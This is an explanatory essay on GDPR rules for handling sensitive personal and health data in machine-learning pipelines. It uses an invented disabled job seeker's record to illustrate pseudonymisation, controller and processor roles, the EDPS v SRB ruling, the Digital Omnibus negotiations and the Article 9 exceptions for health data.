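# Handling sensitive personal records in machine-learning pipelines under the GDPR

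## The path of a record from intake to model

A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns stored records into a trained model, a program that makes predictions from patterns in past examples. Employment services and recruiters use such models to match job seekers to employers, and hospitals and research institutes use them to predict how patients will fare. Both kinds of system often take in health information. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers almost any operation on information about an identifiable living person, from collecting it to erasing it, so each step of a pipeline falls under it for as long as somebody could still work out whom the data describe. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, coded 40 representative works on AI recruitment and found none that directly evaluates privacy, though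 they warn that their set is not a sample of the whole field.

Anna Conti, an invented job seeker, was born on 14 March 1987 and is one of 2,000 people registered at an Italian public employment centre for job seekers with disabilities. Her file lists her tax code, phone number, home address, certified disability of 67%, bookkeeping skills and 14 months out of work. It also contains a case note that mentions multiple sclerosis.

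A model that ranks employers for her can use much less than that. Her skills and time out of work matter, but her address matters only because it determines how far she would have to travel. Staff need her name, tax code and phone number to contact and identify her, but these don't affect which job would suit her. Whether to include her diagnosis is less clear. Multiple sclerosis may limit the work she can do, and a model that ignores such limits will match her to jobs she cannot take. But people with the same diagnosis differ a great deal, so recording the limits themselves (such as no long periods of standing) would improve the matching more and reveal less about her.

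### From intake to deletion

*SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy technologies, divides machine-learning work into three phases: preprocessing, model building and serving. Identifying data is transferred more often than that, so this section follows it through seven stages.

At intake, the centre compiles Anna Conti's full file from what she tells it and what doctors have certified. *A Production-Ready Machine Learning System for Inclusive Employment* (Kuznetsov, Melchiori and colleagues, 2025) describes a matching system built for such a service in Veneto. There, a case manager works with the candidate, an account manager deals with employers, and medical commissions certify the disability. Everything in the file is personal data. Some of it is also data concerning health, which Article 4(15) GDPR defines as personal data about a person's physical or mental health that reveal something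 about their health status. Recital 35 lists disability among the examples, so the figure of 67% and the case note are both health data. Her presence on the register also reveals information about her health, since the centre serves only people with disabilities. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless one of a list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent.

Screening turns the full file into a shorter one. Staff decide what to drop, replace, coarsen or keep, both in each field and within the free text, and ideally only a few people at the centre see the original. They first look for direct identifiers, which are values that point to one person by themselves. The tax code is a direct identifier that also contains other personal details. Anna Conti's would begin CNTNNA87C54, which combines letters from her surname and first name, her birth year, a letter for March, and her day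 of birth plus 40, which is added for women. If the tax code stays in the file, her birth date can still be read from it even after the birth date field is removed.

Quasi-identifiers are harder to spot, because each of them identifies nobody alone but may do so in combination. More than a thousand people in Italy share Anna Conti's birth date. Among the centre's 2,000 the date does far more damage. If their birth dates spread evenly over 45 years, or some 16,400 days, the expected number of other people born on hers is about 1,999/16,400, or 0.12, and she is the only one nearly nine times in ten. Cutting the date down to 1987 leaves about 44 people. If the register covers twenty municipalities of similar size, adding hers brings the group back to about two. One plausible set of screening decisions, with the features that would follow from them, looks like this:

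| Field in the file | Kind of value | At screening | Later, as a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, phone number | Direct identifiers | Drop | None |
| Tax code | Direct identifier | Hold back for the next stage | None |
| Home address | Nearly a direct identifier | Reduce to municipality | Kilometres to each employer |
| 14 March 1987 | Quasi-identifier | Reduce to 1987 | None, or an age band |
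| Disability of 67% | Health data, also a quasi-identifier | Keep | Eligible for quota hiring: yes |
| Bookkeeping skills | Other personal data | Keep | Skill category |
| 14 months out of work | Quasi-identifier | Keep | 12 to 24 months |
| Case note | Health data in free text | Keep only limits on work | One yes/no column per limit |

Pseudonymisation then replaces the tax code with a random code, such as 48213. This stage produces the screened record under its new code and a lookup table linking 48213 to Anna Conti. The table is the pseudonymisation secret, though some schemes use a cryptographic key instead. Article 4(5) GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing after which nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information, provided that the controller keeps that information separate and protects it by technical and organisational measures. A centre that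 stores the lookup table in the same folder as the coded records does not meet this definition.

The centre also has to decide who must be unable to link the coded records to individuals. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this in January 2025 in its draft *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025). The EDPB uses the term pseudonymisation domain for the setting in which nobody should be able to attribute the data to a person. This most often means the authorised recipients who will process the data for a given purpose. Here that would be the data team, who work with 48213 while one or two custodians hold the table. If a team member gains access to the table and looks her up, the centre has a personal data breach and may have to report it, according to ECRIN's summary of *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation*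 (2025). The coded record remains personal data for the centre. In September 2025 the Court of Justice took what a Mondaq commentary calls a relative approach to whether the record is also personal data for an outsider who cannot reach the table, and the EDPB (2026) has since gathered stakeholders' views on that question.

In feature engineering, the data team combines the coded records with data about employers in a feature table. The team replaces fourteen months with a band of 12 to 24 months, and the municipality with a distance. If the centre deals with 250 employers, its 2,000 candidates produce 500,000 person-employer rows, and candidate 48213 appears in 250 of them.

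Training uses that table and a label for each row, such as whether a past placement lasted. In the usual notation, given by Oualha, a model is a function f(x, θ), where x is one row of features and θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the labels. Training produces θ, along with by-products such as separate training and test copies of the table, error reports and saved intermediate versions of the model. More people tend to gain access to the data at this stage, because an outside supplier often does the work. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator that applies the British version of the GDPR, audited suppliers of hiring software between August 2023 and May 2024. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), almost all of them had trained and tested their tools on candidate information they already held, usually after removing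 or replacing identifiers. Many could not show that this reuse was compatible with the purpose for which they had first collected the information. Kuznetsov and colleagues could not access real candidate records because of GDPR constraints, so they trained on synthetic ones.

At the use stage, the model takes in a candidate's features and ranks employers for her. The case manager has to know that the ranking belongs to Anna Conti, so the system must turn 48213 back into her name. A matching service therefore cannot anonymise all its data at intake, though it could anonymise a separate branch used only for training. More people now see some of her information, because the case manager reads the list and the account manager may take it to a company. On the employers' side, National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that the ICO's later work with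 more than 30 employers found automation most common in the early filtering of candidates. A low score at that stage may mean that nobody opens the file.

Deletion has to cover every earlier output: the file, the screened copy, the lookup table, the feature table and its copies, and the logs. ICO auditors found a company that promised to keep candidate profiles for one year but restarted the year whenever it updated one, and so kept most of its database indefinitely. Destroying the lookup table alone does not make the remaining data anonymous. Under Recital 26 GDPR, data are anonymous when nobody can identify the person by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including singling out, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Without its code, Anna Conti's screened record still describes a bookkeeper born in 1987, living in a named municipality, with a certified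 disability of 67% and 14 months out of work, so a former colleague could recognise her. A bare count of how many of the 2,000 have been out of work for over a year would normally be anonymous, and the GDPR would not apply to it.

### Why the order matters

Cleaning data changes only the copy being cleaned. If the data team turns the case notes into word counts before anyone has screened them, the feature table gains a column for *sclerosi*, with a 1 in Anna Conti's row. Deleting the note afterwards does not remove that 1 from the table.

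Distances can also reveal a home address, though less obviously. Suppose the team computes the distances from her exact home address to 250 employers and then deletes the address. Each distance places her home on a circle around an employer whose location is public. Two circles cross at two points, and a third generally shows which one is her home, so anyone can still work out her address from the table with school geometry. Rounding the distances makes the result less precise, but with 250 of them the effect is smaller than one might expect.

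Personal data also persists in copies that people tend not to regard as data. Kuznetsov and colleagues' system screens candidate records before it derives features, which is the right order. It also sends addresses to an external geocoding service to convert them into coordinates. The system then caches the coordinates and the model's predictions, and logs all matching inputs for audit. Each of these steps has a decent reason, and the cache reduces the number of requests to the outside service. But the team can't undo the disclosure of an address, and a log that recorded a full profile in March will still contain it after the team cleans the feature table in June.

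A pipeline cannot always follow the strict order, because accurate distances have to be calculated from an address. Using the municipality instead makes distances less accurate by several kilometres, which may matter to a candidate with limited mobility. Alternatively, the centre can calculate exact distances itself and release only broad distance bands. Fewer people then handle the raw address, but the data team cannot inspect the calculation.

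### Who builds these systems, and who answers for them

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers and processors. Under Article 4, the controller determines the purposes and means of the processing, and the processor processes personal data on the controller's behalf. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), these roles depend on what the parties actually do. A contract can help identify the roles but does not settle them, and a body can be a controller without ever having access to the data.

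The employment centre is therefore the controller for matching Anna Conti, even if nobody there has ever opened the feature table. A software firm that runs the system on the centre's instructions is a processor. If the firm pools the records of several centres to train one product that it supplies to all of them, then by the ICO's reasoning it is the controller for that training, though it may remain a processor for the daily matching. A firm that trains a separate model for each client, using only that client's candidates and on explicit instructions, can remain a processor throughout. The ICO's auditors found one company whose contracts named it as processor, although it had built its candidate database and trained its search tool before it had any of the clients in question, so none of them could have controlled that work.

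Private recruitment often involves two controllers. The staffing-industry body WEC classes the agency and the hiring company as independent controllers in both agency work and direct recruitment, so each is responsible for its own use of a candidate's file.

Hospitals and research institutes tend to split the work further. In an example from the EDPB (2025), hospitals submit patient data, a data centre passes pseudonymised data to research groups inside a secure system, and a separate trust centre holds the means to match the pseudonyms. A board must approve each project. If researchers find a risk that patients should know about, the trust centre reverses the pseudonymisation and the hospital that supplied the data contacts them. A research group that sets its own question would normally be a controller for its study, even if it doesn't have patients' names. If a hospital and an institute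 decide on the purposes and means together, they are joint controllers, and patients can exercise their rights against either.

A processor that starts processing data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing, and the EDPB notes that it may face sanctions for exceeding its instructions. When the work ends, a processor must delete or return the personal data, as the controller chooses, and delete existing copies. How this applies to a trained model is less clear, and the ICO saw contracts that did not mention what would happen to information in AI models after the contract ended.

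At every stage, the controller must follow the principles in Article 5 GDPR and be able to demonstrate that it does. It must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It must collect data for specified purposes, not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes, and hold no more than the purposes require. It must also keep the data accurate, secure them against unauthorised use and loss, and keep them in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

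## When coded records still count as personal data

Every duty described so far depends on the data being personal. Suppose the centre sends Anna Conti's coded record, 48213, to a recipient that cannot look up the code. If the record is still personal data for the recipient, the recipient needs a legal ground to process it, must secure it and must answer Anna if she asks what it knows about her. Otherwise, the GDPR imposes no duties on the recipient for that record.

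Under Article 4(1) GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable natural person.

Whether information relates to a person is usually the easier question. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepts a link through the information's content, purpose or effect. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, gives an example of each. A medical record is about the patient by its content. A car's service record relates to the mechanic if somebody uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. Location data that a firm collects to plan taxi routes relates to the drivers, because it also shows when they take a break. In the centre's feature table, the 67% figure is about Anna Conti by its content. The lack of a lift in a company's office is a fact about the company, but it also relates to her once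 the system uses it to lower that company in her ranking.

### Identifiable by anyone, or by whoever holds the data

Most of the argument concerns identifiability and goes back to a case about website logs. German federal websites stored the time of each visit, the pages requested and the visitor's IP address, the number that an internet provider assigns to a connection. Patrick Breyer, who had visited the sites, sued to stop them from keeping his IP address. The addresses were dynamic, meaning they changed with every new connection, so the government could not tell from them who he was, but his internet provider could.

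*Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2016) summarizes the referring German court's account of a scholarly disagreement over when website visitors' IP addresses are personal data. Under an "objective" criterion, the addresses are personal data for the government even if only a third party can identify the visitor. Under a "relative" criterion, they are personal data for the internet provider, which can identify the visitor, but not for a website operator that would need disproportionate effort to do so.

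The objective reading is simple to apply. Record 48213 would be personal data in everybody's hands for as long as the centre kept its lookup table, and Anna Conti would stay protected if the table leaked. But a recipient would owe duties to people it cannot find, and it would gain little from receiving coded records instead of named ones. The relative reading rewards a controller that really separates the code from the person. But it also gives every holder a reason to conclude that it can't identify anyone, and outsiders have trouble checking that conclusion.

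The Court took a position between the two, considering what the website operator could do itself and with help from others. If German law let the government have the competent authority obtain the name from the provider, for instance after a cyberattack, the addresses were personal data for the government too. But a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, cost and labour that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant.

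In 2023 the Court applied this test to vehicle identification numbers. An association of parts dealers wanted the lorry manufacturer Scania to give independent operators access to vehicle data, including these numbers. *CJEU on Vehicle Identification Numbers* (2023), a note by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, explains that the Court combined the link through content, purpose or effect with the test from Breyer. The number identifies a lorry, but an operator who also has the registration papers can often connect it to an owner. For that operator, the number is personal data if the owner is a natural person. It is then indirectly personal data for Scania too, because Scania supplies it, even if Scania could not identify the owner by itself.

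### EDPS v SRB

The leading case on coded records arose from the failure of Banco Popular Español. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, placed the bank under resolution and wrote down or transferred its shares and certain debts. It asked the consultancy Deloitte to work out whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. The SRB then invited them to comment before it decided on compensation.

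The Court of Justice of the EU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) describes how the SRB collected comments and passed some of them to Deloitte. People who wanted to comment had to prove their identity and their holdings. The SRB then emailed each of them a personal link to a form with seven questions, and its system gave every comment a random 33-digit code. The staff who read the comments could see neither the identity documents nor the key linking codes to people. In all, 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments, and two algorithms flagged 20,101 of these as identical. In June 2019 the SRB sent Deloitte 1,104 comments about the valuation through a secure server that only a few SRB staff could open. Where several people had sent the same comment, Deloitte received one copy and could not tell how many had written it. Only the SRB could connect a code to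 a person, and it kept the codes so that it could prove in court that it had considered each comment.

Five complaints followed because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had failed to inform people about a recipient of their data. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands, and in 2023 the General Court annulled the EDPS's decision. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The case fell under Regulation 2018/1725, the GDPR's counterpart for EU institutions, which the Court interprets in the same way as the GDPR.

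The Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), sets out three findings. One is that an opinion relates to its author because it expresses that person's thinking. The Court of Justice therefore thought the EDPS did not need to examine the content, purpose and effects of the comments, as the General Court had wanted it to do. On this reasoning, a case note relates to the case manager who wrote it as well as to Anna Conti.

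The Court held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data in every case and for everyone. Depending on the circumstances, coding can effectively prevent people other than the controller from identifying the person behind the data, who is then not identifiable to them. The Court left open whether this was true of Deloitte, because it held that the duty to inform arises when the controller collects the data and must be judged from the controller's point of view at that moment. The SRB knew who its commenters were, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

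Article 13 GDPR also requires the employment centre to tell Anna Conti, when it collects her details, who will receive them, or at least what kinds of recipient will. It cannot leave out a research institute just because the institute will see only codes.

Commentators disagree about how much the ruling changed. *When data relate to us*, from the digital rights network EDRi, argues that pseudonymised data remain personal because re-identification is possible. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement that such data are not always personal for everyone, although the argument will often be right in practice. *A new EU ruling may offer a more nuanced view*, from the Swedish research data service SND, reports that some now expect certain coded research data to count as anonymous for recipients who cannot realistically re-identify participants, while others think the Court only clarified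 how strict the assessment must be.

### Whose perspective, and which means

After this ruling, a controller that shares coded records has to assess separately for each holder whether they are personal data, and the EDPB's draft on anonymisation sets out how. Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context so that they can be treated differently. An advertising company that recognises a browser by its settings and chooses adverts for it has therefore identified the user, even if it doesn't know their name.

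Whether data are anonymous is judged from the perspective of the people they are supposed to be anonymous to. A body that publishes something has to consider everyone who might read it. In *OC v Commission*, which concerned an EU press release, those readers included investigative journalists with better research skills than the average person.

Different reasoning applies to a processor, a firm that processes data on a controller's behalf. According to the EDPB, data that are personal for the controller are also personal for the processor, even if the processor cannot identify anyone. The EDPB bases this on the purpose of the GDPR. The law created the role of processor so that controllers could not escape their duties by outsourcing, and it places some duties directly on processors. If a coded copy were anonymous for the processor, the GDPR would not require the processor to secure it or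 report breaches, even though the controller could still link every row to a name.

Whether coded data are personal for an independent holder depends on the means of identification it is reasonably likely to use, including means it could get from others. If a business partner lacks the skill to re-identify people but could easily hire somebody who has it, the EDPB counts that as the partner's own means. A legal right to obtain the missing information also counts, as it did in Breyer. If a holder is reasonably likely to pass the data to somebody who may be able to identify the person, the data are personal for that transfer and for the recipient's later use, and they become indirectly personal for the holder.

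Holders of coded records tend to say they wouldn't identify anyone because the law forbids it, their contract forbids it, or they have no interest in doing so. The EDPB gives these reasons very different weight. A legal prohibition usually counts, because one can generally assume that people obey the law. Evidence can rebut that assumption, for example by showing that nobody enforces the ban, that breaking it is profitable, or that earlier holders of similar data have ignored it.

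A contract is weaker than a legal prohibition because the parties can change or disregard it. The EDPB would let contractual terms support technical measures if the terms are reliable, verifiable and enforceable, but would not treat them as a prohibition by law. An agreement between two parties that both gain from sharing data is poor evidence of how either will behave without oversight.

Lack of motive is an even weaker argument. Motives are hard to prove and they change, and people also identify others by accident or because circumstances force them to. The EDPB does consider whether identification would be valuable enough to the holder to outweigh its cost and risk. An institute therefore does little for its case by saying it doesn't care who 48213 is. It has a better argument if it can show that finding out would take months of work and yield nothing it could use.

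Coded records can count as anonymous if the likelihood of identification is insignificant, even if it is not zero. That likelihood tends to grow as techniques improve and more information becomes available. The EDPB turns the legal standard into three technical criteria for testing a dataset. It also applies the standard to the dataset as a whole, so if the coding protects 1,990 of the centre's candidates but fails for ten, the centre must treat the whole set as containing personal data unless it handles the ten separately.

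### The example record in three hands

The centre's data team sees the code 48213 instead of the name Anna Conti, but because the centre holds the lookup table, the record is still personal data, and health data, when the team handles it. Restricting access to the table lowers the risk of misuse and helps the centre meet its security duties, but the GDPR still applies to the record.

Coded records are also personal data for a hired software vendor that hosts the matching system on the centre's instructions, even if it receives only those records and has no access to the table. The vendor has to adopt the centre's perspective, and it needs a processing agreement. The answer is less clear if the vendor starts using the records to improve its own product. It then determines a purpose itself, so under the EDPB's reasoning the data would be assessed from its own perspective, and it might argue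 that it can't identify anyone from the codes. That argument would probably fail, because the system has to show the case manager a name next to the ranking, so a firm that runs it may be able to reach the names. Even if the argument succeeded, the records would still be personal data for the centre, which would need a legal ground for handing them over for the vendor's purposes.

Coded records are difficult to classify when an independent research institute holds them. In a close parallel from the EDPB, a hospital sends an institute excerpts from patient records that do not by themselves identify anyone. The institute decides what to study and how, and never returns the data. Whether it holds personal data then depends on its own means of identifying the patients.

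Suppose the centre sends the screened record with the code and removes nothing else. Her birth year and municipality leave about two people on the register, as calculated earlier. Italy's targeted placement scheme generally requires a disability above 45%, so there are 55 possible whole-number percentages, from 46 to 100. If certificates were spread evenly over them, the expected number of other candidates who also share her 67% would be about 2/55, or 0.04. Real certificates cluster on certain figures, which raises that number somewhat, but her skills and time out of work would distinguish her from most of the remaining candidates.

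She is the only such person on the register, but that alone doesn't identify her to the institute, which has no copy of the register and would need something else to match the record against. A public professional profile that lists bookkeeping, a small town and a job that ended 14 months ago might be enough, or a researcher who grew up in the town might recognise her. With this much detail, the institute should probably treat the record as personal data, and as health data. A promise in the contract not to try to identify her wouldn't change that.

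The centre can send less detailed data, with a ten-year age band, the province instead of the municipality, and "46 to 73%" instead of 67%. Many candidates would then share each combination, and the data could be anonymous for the institute while remaining personal for the centre. The institute would still have to keep the data away from anyone who knows enough to identify a candidate, such as an employer who interviewed Anna Conti last spring. The centre's security matters too. In another of the EDPB's examples, a media company shares coded data while the key is on badly protected servers, so the data are not anonymous for hackers who could steal both.

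Coded records may also be personal data when a research design includes a route back to the patient. In the hospital network described earlier, researchers who discover a health risk can have a trust centre reverse the code so that the hospital can contact the patient. The researchers never learn the patient's name, but they can cause that particular patient to receive a call, which looks much like distinguishing someone and treating them differently. On that view, the research group holds personal data, and it would be safer to assume so.

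### The fine against Cegedim Santé

A French case from the year before the SRB ruling shows that whether coded records count as personal data can depend on how detailed they are. Cegedim Santé sells practice-management software to doctors. Some of them joined a panel that sent patient data to the company, whose clients used it for health studies. In September 2024 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the company €800,000.

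According to the CNIL's announcement of the fine, the company received patients' year of birth, sex, occupational category, allergies, medical history, height, weight, diagnoses, prescriptions, sick leave and test results, but no names. Each patient of a given doctor had a unique identifier, so the company could join successive visits into one history. The CNIL concluded that the data were pseudonymised, not anonymous, because re-identification was technically possible. The company had therefore processed health data without meeting the requirements that French law sets for such collections. The CNIL also found that the company had unlawfully collected data about past reimbursements from a health insurance service.

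SRB would change the CNIL's reasoning, whether or not it changed the result. Showing that re-identification is "technically possible" is no longer enough if that means possible for anyone at all. The CNIL would have to ask whether Cegedim Santé or its clients could identify patients by means they were reasonably likely to use. Because the company used the data for its own purposes, the CNIL would have to assess identifiability from the company's perspective, and the company could point out that only the doctors knew the patients' names.

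The main weakness was the detail in the records, not the coding. Deloitte received comments on a bank valuation, with duplicates removed, whereas Cegedim Santé received long medical histories. A history is often unique after a few dated prescriptions and periods of sick leave, so an employer or insurer would recognise some patients without any key. A company that supplies the doctors' software would also have to show that it cannot access their files. The fine on Cegedim Santé would probably stand, but a less detailed extract, with no identifier linking one visit to the next, might lead to a different decision.

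### The Digital Omnibus and the definition

In November 2025, while controllers were working out what SRB meant, the European Commission proposed writing its own version of the ruling into the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and technology laws. One amendment would have added to Article 4(1) that information is not personal data for an entity that lacks means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission set technical criteria by implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission had intervened before the Court in support of the SRB, and the EDPB in support of the EDPS.

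Much of the proposal restated the ruling, but its recital went further on onward sharing. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces that recital. It says that if a holder passes information to somebody who can identify the person, the information would become personal data only for that recipient. Under Scania, as the EDPB reads it, the information becomes indirectly personal for the sender as well. So under the recital, if the institute gave record 48213 to an employer who recognised Anna Conti, the employer would come under the GDPR and the institute might not. Read literally, a test based on what each entity can do would also put the hired vendor outside the GDPR, because it has no lookup table.

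IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the EDPB and the EDPS, in a joint opinion, objected to defining what personal data isn't rather than what it is, because this would add to legal uncertainty. They also opposed letting the Commission decide what stops being personal data after pseudonymisation, since that would let it determine the GDPR's scope.

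The Council, where the member states' governments sit, had removed both amendments by 20 February 2026. The governments' written comments from the following month differed. In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Austria welcomed keeping the definition, while Sweden wanted to continue discussing an updated one. In a companion set of the Council's comments, France and Poland welcomed the deletion, though Poland remained open to addressing the subject elsewhere in the law.

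The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (April 2026) proposed a new Article 29a, which would move the "means reasonably likely to be used" test from the recitals into the body of the GDPR. The article would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying a person. The opinion would not directly bind controllers or national authorities.

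Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, attacks this outcome, arguing that the Council cut down the statute, expanded the recitals and gave more power to the regulators whose expansive readings had made reform necessary. The criticism has some merit, because a definition in the GDPR binds regulators and courts alike, whereas an opinion leaves a company to guess whether its own authority will follow it. The Commission's text would have given an institute that holds only codes a clearer answer. The objection is somewhat weaker since July, because the EDPB's draft accepts that data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. But the draft's treatment of contracts, processors and onward transfers still leaves fewer holders outside the GDPR than the Commission's wording would have.

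The Council revised its text again in the autumn. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes a 3 September version that kept the general definition of personal data but stated that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. On 21 October the Council agreed its negotiating position. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation standards. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

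Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members discussed a first draft report in July. According to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, the draft would strengthen privacy protections and roll back some of the measures meant to ease compliance. As of December 2026, Article 4(1) still has its original wording, and a centre deciding whether to send record 48213 to an institute has to work from the Court's judgments and a draft guideline that the EDPB may still revise.

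## Legal grounds for using health information

Record 48213 is health data for the employment centre, and probably also for a research institute that receives it with all its details. To use such a record, the controller must meet one of the six conditions in Article 6 GDPR, as for any personal data, and must also fit one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2). Lawyers sometimes call this combined requirement a double lock.

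### Why one ground is not enough

Article 6 allows processing with the person's consent, to perform a contract with them, to comply with a legal obligation, to protect someone's vital interests, to carry out a public task, or for legitimate interests that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The public task ground fits the centre best, because Italy's Law 68 of 1999 makes the placement services responsible for registering disabled job seekers and finding them work. A private recruiter would more often rely on legitimate interests, a ground that public authorities cannot use when performing their official tasks.

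Lawyers used to disagree about whether a controller that satisfied Article 9 also had to satisfy Article 6. The Court of Justice settled this in December 2023, in *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* (C-667/21). ZQ worked in the IT department of a German medical service that assesses, for health insurers, whether people are fit to work. When ZQ had a long illness, ZQ's insurer commissioned an assessment from the same service. One of its doctors questioned ZQ's doctor and wrote a report. ZQ heard about it, asked a colleague to photograph the report in the archive, and claimed €20,000 in compensation.

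The Court held that the exception for health care and assessing working capacity could cover the report, because the service had acted as a medical assessor and not as ZQ's employer. But the service also had to meet a condition in Article 6.

This matters most to private companies, because Article 9(2) has no counterpart to the legitimate interests ground. A recruiter may have a good business reason to predict which candidates will stay in a job, and that may be enough to justify using their work history. But to use the 67% on Anna Conti's certificate, the recruiter would in practice need her explicit consent or a law that permits the use.

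### Consent from a job seeker

Explicit consent, seemingly the simplest exception, must be freely given, specific and informed under the GDPR. Anna Conti would tick a box beside a sentence such as "I agree that the centre may use my disability certificate to train its matching system." Under Recital 42, her consent would not be free if she could not refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Recital 43 advises against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, especially if the controller is a public authority.

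Anna has been out of work for 14 months and relies on the centre for access to jobs that employers reserve for people with disabilities. She may suspect that leaving the box empty will lower her file's priority, and she cannot check whether it does. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent treat employees' consent as freely given only in exceptional cases, where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. A job seeker usually has less bargaining power than an employee, so the same caution should apply.

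The centre could still rely on consent for an optional use. It would have to give the same service to people who refuse, with a case manager matching them by hand just as quickly, and let people withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. It could also keep people's answers from the staff who handle their cases.

If the centre relied on consent and 1,200 of the 2,000 candidates agreed, the model's feature table would shrink from 500,000 rows to 300,000, and those who refused might differ from those who agreed. Consent suits a separate research project better than the centre's main service.

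### Exceptions that depend on a law

Article 9(2)(b), the exception for employment, social security and social protection, fits the centre better. It covers processing necessary to meet obligations or exercise rights in those fields, if a law or collective agreement authorises it and provides safeguards. Law 68 requires employers with 15 or more staff to hire people with disabilities. A technical committee records each registered person's abilities, skills and inclinations, and the nature and degree of their disability, and compares them with the available posts.

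This is a good basis for using Anna Conti's health data to match her with jobs. The centre needs the 67% figure to establish that she is above the 45% threshold, and her work limits to avoid sending her to unsuitable jobs. Using her diagnosis, multiple sclerosis, is harder to justify. The committee may need it to record the nature of her disability, but the data team doesn't if it already has her work limits.

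Training a model is harder to justify. The centre can argue that its statutory task is to match people well and that the model is only a means of doing so. But training uses Anna's record to benefit other candidates, and the Italian Parliament wrote the 1999 law with a committee in mind, so the law contains no safeguards for machine learning. The Court also tends to read exceptions to Article 9 narrowly. A centre that trains a model only for its own placements has a defensible position, but it would be much safer if a regulation expressly allowed the training. A vendor that wants the records for its general product has no such statutory task and cannot rely on the centre's.

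The substantial public interest exception in Article 9(2)(g) also depends on EU or national law, which must be proportionate and provide specific safeguards. Italy's privacy code lists employment and mandatory placement among these interests, but a legal act must also specify the types of data, the permitted operations and the protective measures. The centre therefore faces much the same question about training as it does under the employment exception.

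The health care exception, Article 9(2)(h), covers the medical commission that certified Anna's disability. It would also cover a hospital that runs a model on a patient's record to help treat them. The people responsible must be bound by professional secrecy, and the centre's data team may not be. The exception is less certain to cover training on past patients' records, since that processing no longer serves those patients' care, and hospitals often rely on the research exception instead.

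That exception, Article 9(2)(j), again requires a basis in EU or national law, along with the safeguards in Article 89(1), such as pseudonymisation where the research can still succeed with it. National laws differ. Italy's AI law of September 2025 declares certain research on AI for preventing, diagnosing and treating disease to be of substantial public interest when public or non-profit bodies carry it out or take part. An Italian research hospital that wants to predict relapses in multiple sclerosis could rely on this law. An institute studying how long disabled people stay in jobs probably could not, and would need their consent or another law.

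### When ordinary data becomes health data

Controllers sometimes try to avoid Article 9 by removing the diagnosis and keeping only facts that look harmless. The Court of Justice has made this difficult in three judgments.

Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned the head of a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania who had refused to file a declaration of interests. The national ethics commission published parts of such declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Such a name is not special category data, but readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing data from which people can deduce such a fact counts as processing special category data.

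A year later, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the Court considered Meta's collection of data on its users' visits to other websites and apps. Some of these visits reveal a user's health, politics or sexuality. The Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company meant to collect sensitive data. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

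*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon. Customers entered their name, delivery address and order. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, considered the link to any customer's health too uncertain because the medicines needed no prescription and people often buy them for relatives. The Court disagreed and held that the orders were health data even though it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves.

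A feature called "needs step-free access", with a 1 in Anna Conti's row, is health data even though the column contains no diagnosis. Someone might need step-free access because of a pram, but on a register for people with disabilities, a reader would conclude that Conti probably has difficulty walking. Under *Lindenapotheke* that probability is enough, and under *Meta* it makes no difference if the conclusion is wrong. The centre therefore needs both an Article 6 condition and an Article 9 exception to use the column.

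Combining health information with employer data doesn't necessarily hide it. Suppose the data team drops the column showing who needs step-free access and instead computes "access suitable" for each person-employer pair, with a 0 only if the candidate needs step-free access and the building lacks it. If 100 of the 250 employers lack it, Anna Conti, who needs it, gets 100 zeros, while a candidate without the need gets none. Anyone can read her need from the new column as easily as from the old one.

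Replacing a diagnosis with a need is still worthwhile, because the centre can show more easily that the need is necessary for matching.

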